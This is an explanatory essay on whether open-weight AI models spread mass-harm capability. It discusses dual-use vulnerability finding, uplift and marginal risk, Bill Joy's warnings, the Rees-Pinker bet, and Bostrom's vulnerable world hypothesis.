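# Open AI access and the spread of destructive capability

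## What does it mean to say that open AI spreads destructive power?

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download, run and modify. Others keep their models on their own computers and let customers use them through a website or app. Supporters of publishing models often call it the democratization of AI. Critics answer that a capability given to everyone also reaches the few people who would use it for mass harm, meaning death, injury or disruption on a scale that only states or large organisations could once cause. The computer scientist Bill Joy raised this worry in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave it a general form. In 2026, an industry letter sided with open models.

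Finding flaws in software is a good example of the kind of ability in dispute. Large programs contain mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read files or take over a machine. A hospital's security team looks for these flaws to repair them, while a criminal looks for the same flaws to steal patient records, or to lock the hospital out of its own systems and demand a ransom. Until they find a flaw, both do the same work of reading code, guessing where it might break and testing the guess. If a free, downloadable AI model does that work well, it can help either of them. An ability that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is called *dual-use*.

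Small and rural healthcare organisations are among the most vulnerable parts of US critical infrastructure, according to *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026). AI tools have begun to find their weak points. *AI scanning tools found security gaps at rail operator and hospitals* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a search by the security company Wiz, aimed at organisations with little money for security, that found access to a hospital alert channel and to sensitive records. A week later, Google said that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide, according to *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026). Defenders found these weaknesses, but an attacker who ran a similar search first would have learned the same things.

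The work also takes less skill than it did. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter "better with words than code" used two free AI models to find a real flaw in a website plugin with more than 40,000 installations in six hours. Otto reported the flaw, and guessed that thousands of others, some of whom "mean harm", were discovering they could do the same. At least one of the two models ran on its developer's own service, so the episode is evidence about skill but provides little evidence about the effect of downloadable models.

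Staff at the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes the result but cautions that finding the flaw is one of several steps, and that a thief must still plant the page where victims will visit it. On this evidence, a downloadable model gives anyone who downloads it a large part of an attack, but not all of it.

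### Open-weight and hosted models

When a developer publishes a model, it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers (often many billions) that are set during training and determine what the model produces from a given input. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A *hosted model* is one that people can use only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access. Journalists and companies often call open-weight models "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most developers who release weights keep back the training data and the training code. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps and interfaces for programmers, up to models published with their data and code and no restrictions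 on use. The important boundary here is between programming interfaces and downloadable weights, because the developer still runs the model at every level below the download.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public, because anyone who has the file can make perfect copies. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, says that open-weight models have "no undo button". Websites that distribute models can take one down, which deters casual users but doesn't affect the copies people already hold. Some releases don't depend on a website at all. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that the French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls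 it. Restricting who receives the weights also does little once they leak. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and about a week later they were on a public file-sharing network. A developer can therefore open a hosted model at any time but cannot close an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the field. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so the point comes partly from a company that publishes open weights itself.

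Monitoring also fails because the developer of a downloaded model cannot, by default, see what users ask it, wherever it runs. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list the possible places: the user's own hardware, rented general-purpose computers, or a service that specialises in running models for others. A specialised service knows which models it is running and could agree to watch for abuse, but no third party is in a position to do this on a private machine. People who hold a copy can also remove the developer's safeguards and share the altered copy.

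These same facts appeal to the hospital. Its security team can run the model on site, so no outside company receives patient data or details of the hospital's security weaknesses. NTIA gives healthcare as an example of an industry where this matters. No supplier can retire the model or cut off the hospital's access.

Hosted and open models differ less sharply in practice than in their definitions. A developer that hosts its model can see a request to find flaws in a piece of code and still not know whether the code's owner or a thief sent it, because the request would read the same. Kapoor and colleagues make this point against the assumption that monitoring alone makes hosted models safe. Open release also does not let everyone use a model, since the largest open-weight models need expensive computers and some expertise to run. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of these models to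 concentrate among well-resourced actors. But they add that a single release exposes a model to every type of actor at once, from ordinary users to organisations as well equipped as the developer, with no way to admit some and exclude others.

### Two meanings of democratization

The word "democratization" suggests voting, or at least a share in decisions. Companies that use it about AI usually mean something else. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, sorted its uses into four:

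- Democratizing *use* means making AI easy for a wide range of people to use. Microsoft, for instance, spoke of making it "accessible to all".
- Democratizing *development* means helping more people build and adapt AI. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world built the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages.
- Democratizing *profits* means spreading the money that AI earns, whether through taxes or through a binding promise by companies to give away part of any enormous windfall.
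- Democratizing *governance* means giving the people whom AI affects an influence over how others use, develop and share it, through legislation, say, or an assembly of citizens chosen by lot.

Seger and colleagues observed that the first three are close to synonyms for wider access, and that any of them can conflict with the fourth. If a public decides by a fair process to restrict an AI system, governance becomes more democratic while use becomes less so. They gave governance precedence because, in their view, wider access is valuable only insofar as it serves the interests and wishes of the people it affects. They gave the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using and which someone could easily use to find new poisons. A small group could run the tool under supervision while everyone who needed the medicines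 received them. Seger and colleagues suggested "broad accessibility" as a plainer phrase for what most companies mean by democratizing AI.

Two meanings of democratization matter for the argument about open release. *Democratization of access* means putting a technology into as many hands as possible, for both use and development. *Democratization of control* means letting the people affected by a technology share in decisions about it, which Seger and colleagues call governance. Sharing profits is a separate issue, because a company can do that without sharing its model.

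Researchers mostly use the access meaning. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), a study of papers on language processing and machine learning, found that the main goals given for democratization were wider access and use, and that 75% of the papers that invoked it gave no goal. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argued for the control meaning, in which AI becomes democratic only when democratic processes govern it. Aviv Ovadya also helped write the 2023 paper, so the two papers are not independent support for that view.

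Access does bring some control, since anyone who downloads a model controls their own copy. Kapoor and colleagues count this among the benefits of openness, because people who build on an open model can decide for themselves what it should and should not do, while users of a hosted model must accept one company's rules. But the decision to publish also affects people who never download anything, including those a misuser might harm, and one company usually makes it alone. Emad Mostaque, then the head of the image-generation company Stability AI, defended open release as a way to keep a "centralised, unelected entity" from controlling such a powerful technology. Seger and colleagues noted that his argument left open who should decide on a release when the stakes are high.

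### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against unlimited open release runs as follows.

1. General AI ability includes destructive ability.
2. Open release gives that ability to everyone.
3. Some people would use it for mass harm.
4. Defence will not fully offset the harm.
5. Withholding the ability would keep it from those people at an acceptable cost.
6. So some capabilities should not be openly released.

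The first four premises are empirical, or nearly so. Premise 1 concerns what models can do and whether their useful abilities come with dangerous ones. US policy has treated this as a real possibility since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which defined the term "dual-use foundation model". NTIA adopts that definition, which covers large general-purpose models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The definition is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "dual-use", which also includes things like kitchen knives. It applies to a model even if the developer has added safeguards.

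Premise 2 is about distribution, and the earlier qualification about computers and expertise applies to it. Premise 3 is about people. It does not require many of them, and a handful would be enough if the ability were sufficiently destructive, but they must have the patience and other means to carry out an attack as well as the wish to commit one. Premise 4 allows that defenders can download the same models. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, plans guides to help healthcare organisations both defend themselves against powerful models and use them. The premise is true only if such efforts fall short. The word "fully" also involves a value judgement, because some harm will get past any defence and somebody has to decide how much is tolerable.

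Premise 5 combines two claims that people often treat as one: that withholding a model keeps its abilities from dangerous people, and that the resulting losses are acceptable. The first is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on how soon another developer publishes an equally good model and whether someone steals the weights first. The second is a moral claim that depends partly on facts. The losses fall on hospitals that cannot afford a hosted service, researchers who need to examine a model's insides, and speakers of languages that no large company serves. Two people could agree on all these losses and still disagree about whether preventing a small chance of catastrophe justifies them. They could also disagree about who is entitled to decide. Democratization of control is therefore a separate consideration, because the people who would bear the losses and the people who would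 face the danger both have a claim to be heard.

The conclusion, step 6, is a moral claim. It requires, in addition to facts, the principle that one ought to withhold a means of mass harm when the downsides of doing so are acceptable. Few people in this debate would reject that principle outright, so most of the moral disagreement is about which downsides count as acceptable.

The conclusion also covers only *some* capabilities, so someone who accepts it can favour open release for nearly every existing model. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models at or near the leading edge in risky fields, to avoid burdening the rest. Bengio and colleagues grant that where a model is too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may well outweigh the added risk. But a developer publishes a model's weights as a whole, so unless there is a way to remove one capability and leave the others,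 withholding that capability means withholding the model.

### Uplift and marginal risk

People gain no new ability from a model that helps them do something they could already do. Much of the disagreement over premises 2 and 3 is therefore about comparisons, and two terms help make those comparisons clear.

*Uplift* is how much better a person performs a harmful or related task with AI than with the tools they already had. If 2 in 100 people can complete a task using books and a search engine, and 5 in 100 can when they also have a model, the uplift is 3 percentage points. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. Otto's six hours make uplift very plausible, given how little the reporter knew at the start, but they do not measure it, because nobody gave a similar reporter the same task without AI.

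*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds to what is already possible with existing tools and models. It belongs to a release and not to a person:

marginal risk = expected harm if the model is released − expected harm if it is not

A model's uplift and its marginal risk can differ. A model might give a novice much more uplift than a search engine does, yet carry almost no marginal risk because an equally good model is already free to download. Conversely, a small uplift to each of millions of users could create a substantial risk if even a few of them mean harm. Marginal risk also accounts for defensive uses, so a release that helps hospitals repair their software has a lower marginal risk than it would without that benefit.

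Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open models. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models for automated flaw-finding to be low. They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at it with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools. The method still applies, but the finding is out of date because it described models much weaker than GLM-5.3.

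Results depend heavily on the baseline. An analyst can compare an open release with a world that has only search engines, with the models already available, or with the same model offered as a hosted service, and may get a different answer each time. Bengio and colleagues point out that using the latest open model as the baseline can miss how small increases accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk of some harm by 5% over the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution slight, but the final risk would be about 63% higher than at the start.

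## Where did the fear of mass destruction by individuals come from?

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had spent 25 years building software and computer networks and did not see himself as an enemy of technology. But he warned that three young fields might give a few people a destructive power that only states had held (Joy, 2000). The fields were genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which aims to build materials and machines molecule by molecule.

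### Joy's argument

Joy observed that the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century were hard to build. A nuclear weapon required raw materials that almost nobody could obtain and information that governments guarded closely, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually required large-scale work. He argued that the new fields would require only knowledge, not large facilities or rare materials, so their accidents and abuses would be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". He called this danger *knowledge-enabled mass destruction*.

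The possibility of self-replicating weapons made this fear worse. An engineered germ or a machine that builds copies of itself can start small and spread, whereas a bomb goes off once. The harm from such a weapon does not depend on how much material the attacker can produce, and the ability to produce more had been one of the main advantages of states over individuals.

Joy also did not expect secrecy to help. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and nobody could cleanly separate the commercial work from the military work. Ideas are also harder to contain than uranium, which has to be mined and refined, because anyone can copy them. Joy wrote of ideas that "once they are out, they are out." Model weights also cannot be recalled once they are released.

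Joy was thinking of attackers like Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a mathematician whose homemade bombs killed three people over 17 years and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski had not been a molecular biologist, like the character in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague* who makes a contagious disease to avenge the murder of his family. In this comparison, the attackers are equally hateful and intelligent and differ only in their expertise.

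Joy's argument is weakest where it moves from knowledge to ability. He asserted that knowledge alone would be enough, but offered little evidence. Someone can know how a virus works and still lack the practical skill to grow it, or the patience to keep trying after repeated failures. The essay also mixes the fear of deliberate misuse with the fear that robots or tiny replicating machines will escape human control. Only the fear of misuse bears directly on who should have access to a technology.

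### Relinquishment and the atomic scientists

Joy considered relying on defence but rejected the idea. The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet, in which tiny machines would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that such a system might attack the living world, and that shields against engineered organisms and robots would not be ready in time. He saw only one realistic alternative, which he called *relinquishment*. People would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

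This goes much further than keeping a model's weights private, since people can still use a hosted model. But Joy's favourite precedent, the United States' unilateral abandonment of its biological weapons programme, rests on reasoning very close to the case against open release. As Joy told it, the government realised that such weapons took enormous effort to create but were then easy for others to copy, and that they might reach rogue states or terrorists. Treaties banning biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed.

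The 1972 treaty is a less encouraging precedent than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed it, then ran a large secret biological weapons programme in breach of it. Joy did recognise that compliance would be even harder to check for commercial technologies, because inspectors would have to look into companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and threaten trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary, even at great personal sacrifice.

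Joy took his sense of urgency from the physicists who built the atomic bomb. They began because they feared Hitler would get one first, but they carried on after Germany's defeat, and Joy thought the main reason was momentum. After the war J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the work, helped write a report proposing that nations hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. A plan based on it went to the United Nations in June 1946, but the UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. Joy concluded that scientists must agree on limits before a race begins. He complained that the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, had started about 15 years too late. He also thought the physicists had faced the easier problem, because civil and military nuclear work could be separated reasonably well and instruments could detect radioactivity.

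### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had written together on how organisations absorb new technology, argued in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) that Joy had extrapolated technical trends without considering how governments, courts, markets and protest movements change them. They cited earlier forecasts that had failed. In 1940 a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat people's homes and power their cars, with only "difficulties of detail" left to solve. In 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100.

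Genetically modified crops were their main recent case. The industry looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years it faced regulation in Europe, protests in India and boycotts elsewhere in Asia. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, and was paying hundreds of millions to deal with the crops the maize contaminated.

Brown and Duguid also questioned whether replication would be unstoppable. They argued that whatever copies itself depends on its surroundings, and that people can organise to change those surroundings, as they have with sanitation, disease reporting and defences against computer viruses. Laboratories watch one another, which limits careless or malicious releases and spreads the knowledge needed to respond. Even the slowness of institutions can be useful when speed is part of the danger. They did not dismiss Joy's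 alarm, and hoped it would prompt society to build new institutions and so prevent what he predicted.

Their own forecasts have a mixed record. They doubted that self-copying nanomachines were close, and 25 years later nobody has built the ones Joy feared. But they also described language processing as "forever-just-around-the-next-corner", and thought computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with a five-year-old's linguistic competence or common sense. They were wrong about that, as today's language models show, and the technical extrapolation they distrusted was the better guide.

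They were half right about modified crops when they quoted a supporter of the technology who had pronounced food biotechnology "dead". In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article written with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the astronomer Martin Rees observes that more than 300 million Americans had eaten modified crops for two decades without harm, while the European Union still restricted them severely. Institutions shaped the technology differently in different places. These differences matter little for maize, but if a technology could cause mass harm, one permissive country might be enough to make it available everywhere.

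Institutions have also restricted dangerous research in biology. Molecular biologists meeting at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on experiments that nobody should do. In 2014 the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, but it relaxed the restriction in 2017. Relying on laboratories to watch one another has failed at least once. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

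Brown and Duguid set out to answer the claim that new technology will wipe out humanity, and their reply works best against that claim. They conceded that people might use the technology to "do savage things to one another". Their argument gives less reassurance about an attack that would kill a million people without destroying society.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees first wrote about these hazards in 2002, when he bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. He made much the same forecast in his book *Our Final Century* (2003).

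The science writer Matt Ridley quotes the reasoning that Rees posted with the bet. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about organised terrorists, but also about "individual weirdos" with the mentality of people who write computer viruses. He thought governments would enforce safety rules about as successfully as they enforce drug laws.

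Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for $400 to charity. He argued that doomsday predictions are easy to make and had all proved false, and that the odds are against any specific kind of extreme event that has never happened before. He also pointed out that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill, intelligence and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. This amounts to a simple multiplication:

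capable attackers = people who want mass destruction × fraction of them able to cause it

Rees and Joy worried about the fraction of would-be attackers who have the skills to cause mass destruction. If new tools increase that fraction tenfold, the number of capable attackers also rises tenfold, even if human nature stays the same. Pinker's argument is therefore reassuring only while the skills remain rare. Rees answered that even one successful attack is too many if the damage spreads around the world.

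Covid-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. The wording excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had jumped from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet was due to be settled in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men agreed to wait for better evidence.

The Metaculus forecasting question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) asked whether two such agencies would judge a laboratory origin more likely than not. In 2022, Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if two agencies from a list of 11 had done so by the end of 2024. None of the 11 had taken that position when Ridley checked the list that December. The question resolved "No" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won under the agreed terms.

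Ridley, who believes the virus came from a laboratory, complained that most of the agencies were never going to take a position. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter replying to Ridley, accepted that his victory would not resolve the scientific question. By then Pinker put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) argues for a laboratory origin, and Carlson (2026), in *Animal spillover?*, reports that the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious disease chief, has revived the debate.

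Proof of a leak would show that biological research can kill millions by accident, but that is only part of what Rees feared. The accident would have happened to trained staff at a well-equipped institute, so it would be little evidence of what a lone attacker could do with knowledge alone.

### Dynamite, the Kalashnikov and open technology

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American security writers began to treat mass killing by small groups as a general threat. *A Policymakers Guide*, published by the US National Defense University, argued that any hostile group, state or individual could cause carnage on the scale of those attacks or greater, and that this ability would outlast al-Qaeda. In *The Future of Violence* (2015), Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum extended the idea to hacking, drones and engineered germs. They argued that these technologies let people attack others from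 far away, so anyone may threaten anyone else. They saw this as a challenge to the state's basic promise to protect its citizens.

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, in *Power to the People* (2019), looked for historical precedents for this "lethal empowerment". She distinguishes closed from open technological revolutions. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), she explains that states run closed revolutions through expensive, secret programmes that need specialised expertise, as they did with nuclear weapons. In an open revolution, companies sell cheap, easy-to-use products to the public, and hobbyists and criminals alike find new uses for them. Cronin thinks the late nineteenth century, when tinkerers invented the radio and the aeroplane, is a better guide to the present than the nuclear age. She also attributes today's openness partly to the US government's decision, from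 1993, to open its maturing information technologies to commercial development around the world.

Dynamite was one of her two main cases. Alfred Nobel invented it by making the explosive nitroglycerine much safer to carry and handle, and miners and railway builders bought it in quantity. Handbooks taught amateurs to use explosives, and from the 1880s anarchists and Irish nationalists set off dynamite in European cities. Her other case was the AK-47, or Kalashnikov, a Soviet army rifle of the late 1940s that recruits could learn quickly and that kept working in mud and sand. The Soviet Union shared the design with its allies, and factories in many countries made tens of millions of copies. The rifle came from a closed state programme and became open only as it spread, rather like an AI model that a large company trains at great expense and then publishes.

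According to Cronin, violent groups take up technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, useful for many purposes, and no longer at the cutting edge. It also helps if a weapon has symbolic power. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholars' responses to Cronin's book, the political scientist Deborah Avant objected that almost all these traits also make a technology useful for good purposes, so a rule that suppresses them could do more harm than it prevents. Cronin had written that regulation is not strangulation. Avant agreed, but thought it far from obvious how to regulate without strangling, especially when policymakers lack technical knowledge. Avant also wondered why the book covered these two weapons and not others, such as other small arms. This is a bigger problem than Avant suggested, because we can't tell which traits made the difference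 by studying only two technologies that spread. We would need to compare them with cheap, portable technologies that violent groups ignored.

The cases show that some people will use a widely available tool for violence, but none involved one person acquiring the power of a state. Dynamite and the Kalashnikov have killed many people through many separate attacks and wars, whereas Joy feared a single release that would keep spreading by itself.

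Cronin's account corrects Joy's assumption that attackers would need knowledge. The users of an open technology often need very little, because its designers have built the knowledge into the product. Someone can fly a drone with a smartphone without understanding how either works.

### Joy's forecast after a quarter of a century

Joy gave dates for some of his predictions. He thought it quite likely that within 20 years there would be a breakthrough in "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything from molecules, but this had not happened by 2020. He expected that by 2030 people could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. The specialised chips that run AI models have already reached roughly that level, although they calculate with less precision. He also thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. Machine intelligence has advanced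 enormously, but mostly as software, and no robots reproduce themselves in the wild.

Joy was right about the direction of change in genetics. The first draft of the human genome came from a $3 billion project, and by 2021 sequencing a person's genome cost less than $1,000. In 2018 a team in Edmonton, Canada, reported that it had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that someone could construct smallpox as well. An attacker may therefore no longer need a sample of a virus, which had been the closest equivalent in biology to Joy's rare raw materials. But the team that synthesised horsepox was made up of trained scientists with a laboratory.

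No individual or small group is known to have carried out the kind of mass destruction that Joy described. This is evidence against his more urgent passages, but it is weaker than it may seem. If the chance of such an attack had been 2% every year since 2000, there would still have been a 59% chance of seeing none in 26 years. Even at 11% a year, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. The absence of attacks rules out a very high constant risk, but not a modest one or one that has only recently begun to grow.

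Joy wrote about intelligent machines mainly as rivals that might replace humanity. In the debate over open models, the concern is that AI could give anyone the expertise he thought would be enough for mass destruction. Expert help from a model removes most of the difficulty if he was right that knowledge was the main obstacle, but much less if the main obstacles were practical skill, equipment and persistence.

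## What follows if almost anyone could cause mass death?

Joy warned that knowledge alone might one day be enough for mass destruction, but he did not say how easy or how deadly a technology would have to be before ordinary policing and defence failed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom made the worry more exact by asking what would happen if anyone could kill on a vast scale, and what people would have to accept to survive.

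### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, since people have not been especially careful.

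Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed to read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, a scenario he calls *easy nukes*.

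In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed the reason. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. The authorities might then have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries, while extortionists, nihilists and curious people destroyed one city after another. In the optimistic version, people abandon the cities, live without electricity or glass, and submit to constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb any more.

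Nuclear weapons are rare mainly because the material is hard to make, a fact of physics that nobody arranged. The energy itself is inexpensive. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, and that a large modern American bomb costs even less per kiloton.

### The hypothesis

According to the *vulnerable world hypothesis*, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The only exception is a civilization that has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines that condition, which describes the present world, by three features:

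- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve common problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few "would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves". Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

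"Devastation" is also a precise term, meaning any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output that lasts for over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom notes that this share is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The number of deaths is also 1,200 times the number of casualties in the bet between Rees and Pinker, so an attack could be by far the worst in history and still fall well short of the threshold.

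Easy nukes would be a *type-1 vulnerability*, which exists when a technology is "so destructive and so easy to use" that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom's other types cover destruction that powerful states have an incentive to cause, damage that builds up from the ordinary choices of millions of people, and accidents. They matter less here because widespread access to a technology creates type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom writes of a discovery that suddenly "democratizes mass destruction", using "democratizes" to mean giving many people access.

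Greater destructiveness can make up for a weapon being harder to make, and vice versa. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive, so that world might not count as vulnerable. It would count as vulnerable if the same five people could, in that time, make a germ that kills billions after a single release, because only one group would have to succeed.

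### An invented calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, and they show only how the parts of the argument fit together. Suppose that 1 in 10 million of the world's 8 billion people is willing to cause mass death, which makes 800 people. Suppose also that anyone who is both willing and able has a 1% chance of carrying out a successful attack in any given year, and that willing people are exactly as likely as everyone else to be able. If *a* is the share of people who are able, then:

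yearly risk of at least one successful attack = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × *a*)^800

| Share of people able | Average number both willing and able | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 | about 0.08% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | about 8% |
| Everyone | 800 | over 99.9% |

The number of willing people is the same in every row. An 8% annual chance of an attack is enough to make one within ten years more likely than not.

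The result depends heavily on the guess about how many people are willing. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing whatever the punishment. One in a million would be 8,000 people, and if one in 100 of them were able, the yearly risk would be about 55%.

These are the risks of a successful attack, not of devastation in Bostrom's sense. If everyone were capable of such an attack, there would be about eight successful ones a year. At a million deaths each, they would take 150 years to kill 1.2 billion people, whereas a sufficiently contagious germ might kill that many in the first attack. The bottom row also assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently. If a single obstacle, such as a vaccine already in stock, had a 50% chance of stopping them all, the yearly risk would be about 50%, however many people tried.

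### When willingness and ability are linked

The example's least realistic assumption is that people willing to cause mass death are as likely as anyone else to be able to do it. As in Pinker's case against Rees, the risk depends on what share of the *willing* are able, which could differ greatly from the share of the general public.

The risk depends on whether people who want to kill indiscriminately are more or less likely than others to be able to cause mass death. In the middle row, where 1 in 100 members of the public is able, the yearly risk is about 8% if the willing are as likely to be able as anyone else. They may be unusually impatient, isolated or disorganised, and if they are a tenth as likely to be able, the risk falls to about 0.8%. But someone who badly wants to cause mass death has a reason to spend years learning how. If the willing are ten times as likely to be able, the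 risk rises to about 55%.

A new tool can also change the link between willingness and ability. Expertise has usually required years of study, during which many people lose interest and teachers or colleagues may notice that something is wrong. Suppose that at first 1 in 10,000 members of the public could cause mass death, but only 1 in 100,000 of those willing to do it. A tool then lets people skip the training, which raises the figure to 1 in 100 for both groups. Ability among the public has risen a hundredfold, but the yearly risk has risen about a thousandfold, from 0.008% to about 8%. If the most determined attackers had already acquired the expertise, the same tool would add much less risk.

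How far an AI model could make someone able to cause mass death depends on what that ability requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project on open-weight models, divides an attacker's profile into six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can readily supply knowledge and some skill, and it may save time, but it can't provide a laboratory or a loyal team. A person who lacks only knowledge would therefore gain far more from it than a person who lacks all six.

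Willingness, ability and the scale of attacks may also rise together. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt it, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. These factors multiply, so if each rose by half, the expected harm would more than triple. The paper concludes that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm, mainly by raising the success rate.

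### The price of protection

Bostrom considers four general ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. People could restrict technological development, change human motives so that nobody wants to cause destruction, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

He rejects a complete halt to technology as unrealistic and catastrophic in itself. He favours *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can delay a threat, but it won't solve a problem for which no adequate defence exists.

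Changing motives looks even less promising to Bostrom, who estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The estimate is low because no one knows how many attackers a future black ball would require. It might be one or several thousand, and Bostrom suggests treating each tenfold step in that range as roughly equally likely. If the residual contains 8,000 people, halving it averts devastation only when the technology requires more than 4,000 of them, which on this assumption is about 8% of cases.

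Secrecy also becomes less reliable as more people are able to break it. Bostrom points out that if many people can each decide to publish something dangerous, somebody probably will, even if most of them judge it unwise. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous model and releasing it, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 65%.

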